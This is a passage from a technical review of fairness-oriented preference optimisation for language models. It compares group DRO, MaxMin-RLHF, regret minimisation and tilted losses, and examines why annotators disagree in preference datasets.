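The size correction makes updates noisy when a group is very small. If a group has 1% of the pairs, each draw from it has 100 times its normal effect. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, but their bound also depends on the size of the smallest group. If that group has 1% of the data instead of 10%, guaranteeing the same accuracy takes ten times as many steps. The proof covers convex losses, such as the loss when training only the last layer, but not ordinary fine-tuning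 of a whole network. It applies to the average of the models produced during training.

Group DRO can also make the model worse on average, because it ignores any improvement outside the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues therefore offer a compromise with a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights. With equal $\mu_g$, setting $\chi = 0$ gives inverse-size weighting and $\chi = 1$ gives full group DRO. In their simulations, raising $\chi$ lowered the highest group loss and raised the average loss. They leave open how to choose $\chi$. They say the method offers no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and similar in difficulty.

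### A test on opinions from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues ran a test on a language model using GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They took the questions for Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country and listed the possible answers by letter, and the model had to reply with one letter. In each pair, the preferred response was the country's most common answer and the rejected one was another answer picked at random.

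The experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The model was fine-tuned on the most common answers, then given preference training with and without group weights. This training used IPO (identity preference optimization) instead of DPO. IPO penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio in the margin formula and a fixed target, which stops the margin from growing without limit. The experiment therefore tests the group weights but not group-robust DPO itself, which was run only on simulated data.

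Over five runs, the group weights lowered the loss of the worst-off country, raised the share of its pairs that the model ranked correctly, and brought the countries' losses closer together. Ramesh and colleagues show these gains only in plots. The test set contained a tenth of the questions, or about 30 to 70 per country, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

The two countries with the highest losses were already behind before preference training started, so Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model itself had trouble with them. If their plots number the countries in the order the text lists them, the two are Egypt and Japan. Japan has more data than any other country, so weighting by inverse group size would have reduced its influence, although they didn't run that comparison on Gemma.

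Ramesh and colleagues do not report that the method narrows the gap between groups by 34%, so that second-hand claim remains unconfirmed. Numbers in surveys of this field need checking against the original papers. For example, in Sharma and colleagues' own table, CultureSPA, which has a separate reward component for each culture, reduces the distance between the overall score and the worst culture's score only from 25 points to 22, though they write that it halved the "equity gap".

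The Gemma experiment provides limited evidence about minority preferences, partly because the prompt names the country, so the model never has to choose one answer for countries that disagree. Ramesh and colleagues prove a related result. If developers already have a reward for each group and apply the worst-case rule only when they train the model to maximise it, the best model is the same as without the rule, because one model can contain the best policy for every group. The group weights can still help when data, training time or model capacity is limited.

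The other choice is to count only each country's most common answer as preferred. If a country splits 40%, 35% and 25% over three answers, the 40% answer is preferred in every pair that includes it, and the data leaves out the preferences of the other 60% of people. The method then protects countries from one another but can't protect minorities within them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, avoided this problem with the same survey by simulating individual annotators. On a question about using the army against drug traffickers, each simulated Mexican annotator has an 84% chance of supporting it and a 13% chance of opposing it, so opponents still appear in the data.

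### Why a high loss can mislead

Group DRO treats the group with the highest loss as the worst off. But a group can have a high loss because its members disagree with one another, and giving the group more weight doesn't reduce that disagreement.

Suppose a share $p$ of a group prefers one response and the rest prefer the other. If the model gives probability $q$ to the first response winning, the group's average loss on the pair is

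$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest when $q = p$, where the model predicts the split exactly. The lowest possible loss is 0.199 for a group that agrees 95 to 5 and 0.693 for a group split 50-50. Every pair also has a loss of 0.693 before training begins, so training cannot bring the divided group's loss on new pairs below where it started.

This example combines both groups in one dataset and names the group in each prompt, so that fitting one group doesn't worsen the fit to the other. Group A agrees 95 to 5 on every pair, and group B is split 50-50. The table shows the model at successive stages of learning group A's preferences. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that a model trained only for that group could reach.

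| Margin on group A's pairs | Loss, A | Loss, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (untrained) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.494 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.693 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 2.94 (fully learned) | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Once training starts, group B always has the higher loss, so its weight keeps growing. With $\eta = 0.01$ and group A fully learned, another 1,000 draws would multiply B's weight relative to A's by about 140. The highest group loss is 0.693 in every row, so the untrained model already minimises the group DRO objective. In practice, the model would learn something about group A before A's weight became tiny, but this would not lower the objective.

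The extra weight doesn't help group B either, because half of the group's labels push the model one way and half the other. The weight may even do harm, because a large model can memorise individual labels, which lowers the loss on the training pairs but not on new ones. A group of careless annotators who often picked at random would get the same priority.

This assumes that group B must be treated as a unit. If it consists of two camps that a developer could tell apart, such as religious and secular users, a separate model for each camp could reach a much lower loss. Each camp then has high regret even though the group as a whole has none. A loss that stays high can therefore mean that the groups are too broad.

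The Gemma experiment could not have run into this problem. Each country's most common answer always won, so every country looked unanimous and a model could in principle fit all of them perfectly. Real annotators from the same country would disagree with one another, and more in some countries than in others.

### Reward as the measure

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, define the worst-off group as the one that gets the lowest reward from the model's responses. They train a separate reward model for each group and then choose the language model that maximises the lowest expected reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model:

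$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_g(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which is to maximise the utility of the person who has least. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model toward that group's reward. Reward measures how much a group likes what the model writes, whereas the loss used in group-robust DPO measures how well the model predicts what the group would choose.

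They motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. Suppose a developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and trains a language model on it. For any group with distinctive preferences, the result falls short of the best model for that group by at least

$$C\,\varepsilon\,(1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the group's share of the population, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much more distinct its preferences are than those of the other groups. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. $C$ collects the remaining constants, including the strength of the KL penalty. The shortfall is a form of regret because it compares the shared model with one trained for the group alone.

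The bound depends less on group size than the name suggests. If a group's share falls from 50% to 10%, the factor $1-s$ rises only from 0.5 to 0.9. Even a group that makes up half the population has a guaranteed shortfall if its preferences are distinctive enough. The theorem concerns averaging everyone's preferences into one reward, so it doesn't rule out a better single model. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single model, which usually can't be the best one for every group.

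In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences, and the researchers trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two. With equal numbers of users, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of two to one, its accuracy for the minority had already fallen to 49%. At ten to one, it was 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing, and 72% for the majority.

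They then trained language models based on Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's from each group's point of view. The table shows win rates for the group that was in the minority when the numbers were unequal.

| Pair of simulated groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
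| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Compared with the ten-to-one models, MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minority and slightly higher for the majority. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on data with equal numbers of users in each group. If so, the fairer comparison is with the single-reward model trained on equal numbers, where the gain is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could be chance. GPT-4 acted as both the annotators and the judge, so the results are weak evidence of how real minority users would rate the answers.

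Maximising the minimum can serve both groups when they want compatible things. In an experiment with the older GPT-2 model, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The minority could gain with little loss to the majority because the two preferences were about different features of the text. That wouldn't have been possible if the majority had wanted long reviews.

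### Regret as the measure, with groups inferred from choices

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret, but they measure it in reward instead of loss. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best model $\pi_g^*$, minus the average reward it gets from the shared model:

$$R_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_g^*}[r_g(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(x,y)]$$

They train the shared model to keep the highest group regret low. The training resembles group-robust DPO. Each group's weight grows exponentially with its regret, and the model is trained with a weighted DPO loss. A group that is hard to please gets no extra weight unless a different model could please it more.

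Their method doesn't need demographic labels. It infers a small number of annotator types from the choices people make, in a procedure called EM-DPO:

1. Start with several copies of the language model, one for each supposed type.
2. For each annotator, estimate the probability that they belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts all of their choices.
3. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's pairs, weighting each annotator by the probability that they belong to its type.
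4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The finished copies serve as the best models for their types when calculating regret.

Such types need not match any demographic group. That can be an advantage, because people in a country split between two camps may be sorted into two types, each with consistent preferences. But a small demographic minority could be spread over several types and get no weight of its own.

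The number of comparisons per person limits what any such method can infer. Suppose half the annotators have exactly opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair then splits 50-50, whatever those tastes are. If each person compares only one pair, even unlimited data can't reveal the two types. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking people to choose the best of three responses solves the problem if the responses vary enough. Many varied comparisons from each person would also work.

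They tested this with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per simulated user. Models trained with the true labels (and more data) ranked 76% and 77% of pairs correctly for the two opposite personalities. Models trained with inferred types ranked 58% correctly for both when users chose among three options, and 52% and 55% when they chose between two. Inferred types were a weak substitute for true labels here, although the researchers had designed the case to be difficult.

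For the shared model, an experiment with Mistral 7B compared the highest regret of any inferred group under three approaches. The mixture answers with one of the specialised models, chosen at random.

| Data | Plain DPO | Equal mixture of specialised models | Minimising the highest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey answers from four countries | 3.18 | 3.54 | 1.73 |
| Artificial personalities | 4.14 | 6.26 | 3.44 |

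The paper describes the method as almost halving regret on the personality data. That is true compared with the mixture, but the reduction compared with plain DPO is only 17%. One of the four inferred groups was slightly worse off than under plain DPO, with a regret of 1.74 instead of 1.46. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method minimises the same quantity that the table reports, and that quantity is calculated using rewards from the specialised models.

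The survey results also suggest that the worst-off group isn't always the smallest. Chidambaram and colleagues identify the group with the highest remaining regret as Mexico, which supplied 30% of the annotators. By the same labelling, Britain supplied only 15%, but its regret under plain DPO was 0.78, compared with 3.18 for Mexico.

Calculating a group's regret requires a good estimate of how well a model could serve that group, which is hardest to get for small groups. A model trained on a few hundred pairs may serve its group poorly. The shared model then looks acceptable by comparison, and the group's regret is underestimated, so the group could lose priority.

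### One example, three answers

The choice of measure can change what a model writes, as the three types of summary reader in Shirali and colleagues' example show. The first type's rewards for long, medium and short summaries are 4, 1 and 0, the second's are 0, 1 and 4, and the third's are 0, 1 and 0. The table assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal which type is reading, that each type compares every pair of lengths equally often, and that the KL penalty is small enough to ignore. Its last three columns show each type's average reward.

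| Rule | What the model writes | Prefers long | Prefers short | Prefers medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise the highest loss | Same as the reference model (here, a third of each) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Maximise the lowest reward | Always medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise the highest regret | Half long, half short | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the measure is loss, training has no effect, because all three types start at 0.693 and any change that lowers the loss for some of them raises it for another. When it is reward, the third type determines the outcome, because it gets nothing from long or short summaries. When it is regret, the other two types determine the outcome. Medium summaries would give each of them a reward 3 below the 4 they could have had, while the third type can never lose more than 1. As a result, readers of the third type never get the medium summaries they prefer.

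Another problem with maximising the lowest reward is that it requires comparing rewards across groups. Adding 2 to all of the third type's rewards wouldn't change any of its choices, but the rule would switch from medium summaries to half long and half short, because the third type would no longer seem badly off. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each group, and preference comparisons alone can't determine where each model's zero should be. Regret avoids this problem because any constant added to a group's rewards cancels in the subtraction. But regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry model sets according to how consistently people choose. A group whose members often contradict one another will therefore seem to have little at stake.

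## What each weighting does to one contested pair

Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt. 80% prefer A, and the other 20% sincerely prefer B. The prompt doesn't reveal which group the user belongs to, so the model has a single margin $m$ for everyone. Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the probability the model assigns to A being preferred. A label for A has a loss of $-\log p$, and a label for B has a loss of $-\log(1-p)$. This section compares the values of $p$ that the weightings lead to. The figures below follow from the loss formulas, not from an experiment, and assume that training can set $m$ freely.

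With uniform weighting, training minimises $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.80$. The model's prediction then matches the 80/20 split, with a loss of 0.223 on labels for A and 1.609 on labels for B.

Group DRO, with the two camps as its groups, minimises the higher of the two losses. Raising $p$ lowers one loss and raises the other, so the best it can do is make them equal, at $p = 0.50$ and a loss of 0.693 each. DPO starts from exactly this point, so under group DRO the model learns nothing about this pair. (Weighting by inverse group size also gives 0.50, since it makes each label for B count four times as much as a label for A. So does minimising the highest regret in loss, because a separate model for either camp could bring its loss to zero.)

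### The tilted loss

A single formula covers both of these results and much of what lies between and beyond them. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replaced the average loss over $N$ examples with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. In the gradient, each example has a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. A positive $t$ therefore favours high-loss examples and a negative $t$ favours easy ones, in the sense of low loss. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average. At the extremes it becomes the highest single loss ($t \to \infty$) or the lowest ($t \to -\infty$).

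A longer version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2023), shows that a positive tilt amounts to a game much like group DRO's. An adversary picks the example weights to maximize the weighted loss, but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty shrinks as $t$ grows. With a negative tilt, the player choosing the weights tries to minimize the loss instead, under the same kind of penalty.

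For the 80/20 pair, setting the derivative of the tilted loss to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 4^{\,1/(1+t)} \qquad (t > -1)$$

| Tilt $t$ | $p$ | Loss on labels for A | Loss on labels for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 or below | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.061 | 2.833 |
| 0 (uniform) | 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.626 | 0.765 |
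| approaches ∞ | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Other pairs in the dataset don't change these values, because they scale the weights of both labels by the same amount.

At $t = -1$, the minority labels no longer stop the model from moving toward A, because the tilt cancels the difference in DPO's built-in weights. A label for A has a tilt weight proportional to $p$ and a built-in weight of $1-p$. For a label for B, the two are swapped. Both products are $p(1-p)$, so at any margin all labels push equally hard, and the 80 for A always outweigh the 20 for B. Under uniform weighting, the labels for B push harder as the model moves toward A, which stops it at 0.80.

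When $t$ is below $-1$, labels that match the model's current ranking affect training more than the rest, so whichever response is ahead tends to stay ahead. With $t = -2$, training that starts at $p = 0.50$ moves toward A, but if $p$ were below 0.20, it would move toward B, even though 80% of annotators prefer A.

### Where published methods fall on this scale

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which is the tilted DPO loss with $t = -1/\beta'$, where $\beta'$ is separate from DPO's $\beta$. The recommended default, $\beta' = 1$, gives $t = -1$ and so ignores the minority altogether on this pair. With $\beta' = 2$, which Wu and colleagues describe as risk-tolerant, $p$ would be 0.94. They built the method to resist labels flipped by mistake. Their example has two pairs, one clean and one flipped, with losses of 0.1 and 1.0. At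 $\beta' = 0.1$, the clean pair gets a weight of 2.0 and the flipped pair gets almost none. At the default, the weights would be 1.42 and 0.58.

Wu and colleagues' objective uses the nearby distribution of pairs with the *highest* log-likelihood, which is the most favourable case, although they describe it as the worst case and the method's full name, Distributionally Robustifying DPO, suggests the same. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same direction of weighting, in which a pair's weight grows with the probability the model already gives to the labelled choice.

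KLDPO, introduced by Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, has a similar name but does the opposite. It weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. If those weights stay fixed during a step, this is a tilt of $t = 1/\tau$. The paper used $\tau$ from 0.1 down to 0.005, so $t$ ran from 10 to 200 and $p$ would fall between 0.53 and 0.50. KLDPO therefore comes close to group DRO's result on this pair without using group labels.

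Such strong tilts didn't ruin training. With Llama-3.1-8B and $\tau = 0.01$, KLDPO raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.62 to 0.75 and on a mathematics test from 0.03 to 0.22, although the score on a multistep reasoning test fell from 0.44 to 0.36. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which favouring misranked pairs did worse than DPO. The data may explain the difference, because each KLDPO pair set the best of ten responses against the worst, as scored by one reward model, so a misranked pair was probably worth learning.

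The easy-pair methods described earlier also lead to a definite $p$:

- **FocalPO** with $\gamma = 0.05$ settles near 0.82, barely above uniform weighting. Its factor $p^\gamma$ acts much like a tilt of $-0.05$. (This is only a local solution. The loss also falls toward zero once the margin grows past about 20, but training that starts at zero has no reason to go there.)
- **Selective DPO** scores labels with models trained by ordinary DPO, which would put the labels for B at a loss of about 1.609. They could survive the cut only if those models gave the annotator's choice less than a 20% chance on at least half the dataset. In practice every label for B goes, and $p$ rises toward 1.
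- **A majority vote** of five random annotators picks A 94% of the time. Over many prompts that split 80/20, uniform weighting on the voted labels gives $p = 0.94$, about the same as a tilt of $-0.5$. Larger panels bring it closer to 1.

The choice of weighting matters much less when nobody dissents, because every label then moves the model in the same direction. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO, Dr. DPO and group-robust DPO on questions about EU financial regulation. The 359 training pairs came from questions on which all three AI judges agreed. The trained models scored 2.085, 2.074 and 2.056 on a five-point scale. The test had only 100 questions, so it could have missed a small difference, but the formulas predict near-equal scores for unanimous data.

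### From predicted preferences to written responses

A model with $p = 0.80$ predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A. It does not write A 80% of the time. Rearranging the margin formula gives the odds of the two responses:

$$\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}\; e^{m/\beta}$$

Under uniform weighting, $e^m = 4$, so training multiplies the reference model's odds of A by $4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the trained model writes A with a probability of 99.9999%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and illustrates it with the same 80/20 split. It gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, and at 0.01 the multiplier would be $4^{100}$.

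So plain DPO nearly eliminates the minority's preference from the model's responses, even without extra weight on easy pairs. The table gives the model's probability of writing B at $\beta = 0.1$, counting only these two responses.

| Weighting | Multiplier on the odds of A | Chance of B, indifferent reference | Chance of B, reference favours B 1,000 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tilt −0.5 | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 billion |
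| Uniform | 1.05 million | 1 in 1.05 million | 0.1% |
| Tilt 1 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 49% |
| Tilt 9 | 4 | 20% | 99.6% |
| Group DRO | 1 | 50% | 99.9% |

A shift this large is plausible. The log-ratio has to change by 13.9, which means moving each token's log-probability by about 0.035 if both responses are 200 tokens long. Real training may still stop short of this because developers often make only one pass through the data.

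The last column matters for group DRO because its solution for this pair is a margin of zero, which leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. If the reference model almost always wrote B, the trained model still does, although 80% of annotators prefer A. Equal losses mean only that the model has moved equally far toward both camps, in this case not at all, and not that it serves them equally well.

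Someone who wants distributional pluralism, with A written 80% of the time, needs a multiplier of 4 and a reference model that is equally likely to write either response. At $\beta = 0.1$, a tilt of 9 happens to give that multiplier (in general, the tilt needed is $t = 1/\beta - 1$). The model would then write A 80% of the time but predict that only 53% of annotators prefer it.

Slocum and colleagues get there without touching the weights. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one with strength $\alpha$ that rewards varied output and one with strength $\beta$ that keeps the model near its reference. The loss on one pair becomes

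$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives DPO. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A on the example pair are 4 to 1 if the reference model gives both answers equal odds, and still 2 to 1 if it favours B by 1,000 to 1. Mistral-7B trained this way eventually lost quality as its variety increased, and settings between the two extremes worked best. Label noise is one suspected reason, because a model that reproduces every split in the data also reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

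### Changing who holds the minority view

The 80/20 split can arise in several ways. The next table gives values of $p$ for cases that differ only in who gave the labels for B.

| Source of the labels for B | Uniform | Tilt −0.5 | Tilt 1 | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate group, not named in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A fifth of every group | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
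| 10% of one group and 30% of another of equal size | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| A careless group that picks at random (40% of labels) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first three columns never change because weights on individual pairs depend on each label's loss, which is the same whoever gave the label. Group DRO's weights depend on how the labels are distributed across groups.

When a fifth of every group prefers B, all groups have the same loss at every $p$, so group DRO gives the same answer as uniform weighting. It therefore doesn't protect dissenters who share no recorded characteristic. In the third row, the more divided group has the higher loss whenever $p$ is above 0.50, so the solution is $p = 0.70$, which matches that group's own 70 to 30 split. Minimising the highest regret instead would give 0.81, because regret excludes the unavoidable part of each group's loss. Even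 0.70 does little for the dissenters' chance of seeing B, because at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800.

If the labels for B are random errors, everyone actually prefers A, so the best value of $p$ is 1 and a negative tilt moves the model toward that value. When Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted 40% of the labels in an image classification task, using $t = -2$ raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. They note that the noise was random, which lets a model find the pattern in the clean examples. Labels from people who consistently prefer B also follow a pattern, and a negative tilt can suppress it along with the noise.

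Group DRO does not correct errors that are spread evenly, and it increases the effect of errors that come from one careless group. In the last row, 60% of the labels come from a careful group that always picks A, and the rest come from people choosing at random. The careless group's loss is lowest at $p = 0.50$, where it is 0.693. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, so it settles at 0.50, and the careful group's unanimous preference has no effect on the model.

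Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on random errors by flipping labels in Anthropic's comparison data and training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. With 40% of labels flipped, the Dr. DPO model ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, against 55.2% for DPO. With no labels flipped, it still led by 66.2% to 63.6%, which they take as a sign that the original data contain errors. That inference is weak, because on the 80/20 pair a model with $p = 0.80$ and one with $p = 1$ both rank A first and both match 80% of test labels, whether the labels for B are mistakes or sincere. Some work on robust training doesn't distinguish mistakes from sincere disagreement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, lists both human subjectivity and inconsistent behaviour as sources of noise.

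Naming the group in the prompt removes the conflict, because each unanimous group then has its own margin and every weighting has the same ideal solution. If the models that score the labels haven't learned to use the group's name, though, the labels for B look hard and a filter removes them before the final training run. The conflict also can't arise when the groups share no prompts. Ramesh and colleagues suggest one such use for their method, in which the groups are school subjects such as mathematics and chemistry.

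### When the two kinds of weighting conflict

Group DRO compares average losses over everything a group labelled, so its result for one pair also depends on the rest of the data. Suppose that only half of each camp's pairs are like this one. On the other half, camp B is unanimous and the model fits its labels perfectly, while camp A's members split evenly, so camp A's average loss there can't fall below 0.693. The camps' overall average losses are then equal at $p = 0.67$ instead of 0.50. If only a tenth of the pairs are like this one, they are equal at $p = 0.998$. Camp A's internal disagreements on other pairs raise its weight on this one, and group DRO ends up favouring the majority more than uniform weighting does.

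Easy-pair emphasis and group DRO therefore move the model in opposite directions on a contested pair when dissent follows group lines, the prompt doesn't name the group, and the dissenting group has the higher average loss under uniform weighting. If only the last condition fails, both can move the model toward the majority's preference.

When dissent is spread evenly across groups, a group weight doesn't change the 80/20 split inside each group, because it multiplies every label in the group by the same number. A negative tilt on pairs does change that split, but it leaves the balance between groups alone if all groups are alike. A developer could therefore use both, as Li and colleagues do with separate tilts for examples and groups. But if the tilt has already removed the influence of sincere dissenters within each group, no choice of group weights can restore it.

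## Whether hard pairs are errors, near-ties or real disagreement

The usual argument for dropping pairs with a high loss is that most of them are labelling errors or near-ties. A model can learn little from either, so dropping them should do little harm. But if many of these pairs reflect real disagreement, dropping them also discards sincere preferences.

A single label can't show which kind a pair is. Further annotation could, because the three kinds should respond to it differently:

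| Kind of pair | Same annotator, asked again | Other annotators | Reported strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Usually reverses the choice | Mostly prefer the other response | Varies |
| Near-tie | Reverses about half the time | Split | Ties and slight preferences |
| Real disagreement | Repeats the choice | Split | Often strong on both sides |

Few preference datasets record any of this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

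### Flipping the hardest labels

Gao and colleagues argue that labeling errors are not the main reason hard pairs hurt training, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. They tested this on Mistral-7B with about 7,000 pairs.

However, reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the hardest pairs were mislabelled, reversing them all would leave 70% mislabelled. The test is good evidence that most hard pairs are not errors, but a large minority of them could be. It also can't detect near-ties, where neither label is better. On a contested pair, it only swaps one side's choice for the other's.

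Gao and colleagues ran this test on the cleaner of their two datasets. Hard pairs did more harm in the other, UltraFeedback, and they link this to known labelling errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Gao and colleagues flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that the reward model ArmoRM marked as wrong, which raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by less than one percentage point.

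Errors seem common among the hardest pairs. In the three easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues print, the rejected response is full of giggling and baby talk. In one of the three hardest, the user asks whether a sentence follows from a text, and the answer "Yes." is rejected in favour of a gushing reply that never picks one of the options. The model had apparently learned that such replies are rejected, so the loss was high when one was labelled as chosen. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* gives a similar case, in which a reward model had labelled a wrong answer as the preferred response. The language model's implicit reward was −8.9 for the wrong answer and −3.4 for the correct one.

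*Dataset Cartography* (2020) found the same pattern earlier in text classification by tracking a model's confidence in each label during training. Examples on which the model's confidence stayed low were often mislabelled, whereas those on which it fluctuated were ambiguous. Low confidence doesn't separate errors from sincere dissent, though, because a model that has learned the majority's preference will also have steadily low confidence in a minority's labels.

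### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators on each of 12,000 pairs, and they score each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two. A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs diverge, and in MultiPref, 39% do. Fewer pairs have strong preferences on both sides, 15% in HelpSteer2 and 11% in MultiPref.

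Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
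| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that individual taste or unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. They developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. The individual percentages are rough, because at these sample sizes a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 points.

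The study is weaker evidence against annotation error than it first appears, because none of its ten categories covers an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. "Errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. If someone misclicked on a pair with one long and one short response, "length" would still look like a plausible cause. Xu and colleagues' position paper on human label variation cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements, but the study didn't measure annotation error.

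Annotators can also disagree often without having different tastes. If four people had identical tastes but were as inconsistent as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated their choice 68% of the time, they would split on 56% to 59% of pairs, depending on how the inconsistency was spread across pairs. That test was small and used a different task, so it isn't a baseline for MultiPref. Still, a split vote alone doesn't prove that annotators have different values. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain by inconsistency.

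Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement over a pair, and people of the same age, country and religion can disagree about whether an answer should be 53 words or 356. A contested pair therefore doesn't imply that a demographic minority is being outvoted, though disagreements over refusals may be more closely tied to people's backgrounds.

### What the first HelpSteer2 release left out

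Nvidia's original release of HelpSteer2 excluded much of this disagreement. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe the process:

1. Three annotators scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators joined.
2. The dataset kept the three annotations that agreed most. The vendor also removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others.
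3. A pair stayed only if the remaining helpfulness scores for each response were within 2 points of one another. This removed about 10% of samples.

About half of all annotations were left out. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although clearer instructions also contributed. When Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded annotations, agreement about which response was better was only 0.389.

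The 2-point rule applies to the scores for each response, not to the choice between responses. Suppose three annotators give response A scores of 4, 4 and 2, and give response B 2, 2 and 4. The third annotator prefers B while the other two prefer A, but each response's scores differ by at most 2 points, so the pair stays. If A instead gets 5, 5 and 2 and B gets 4, 4 and 1, all three prefer A, but the scores break the rule because the third annotator is stricter than the others.

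Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect subjectivity or individual preferences, and they chose the threshold to balance keeping data against reducing noise. A large reward model trained on the resulting data scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. But every RewardBench task has one response marked as better, so the score doesn't measure how the model handles pairs on which people disagree.

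### Whether loss identifies contested pairs

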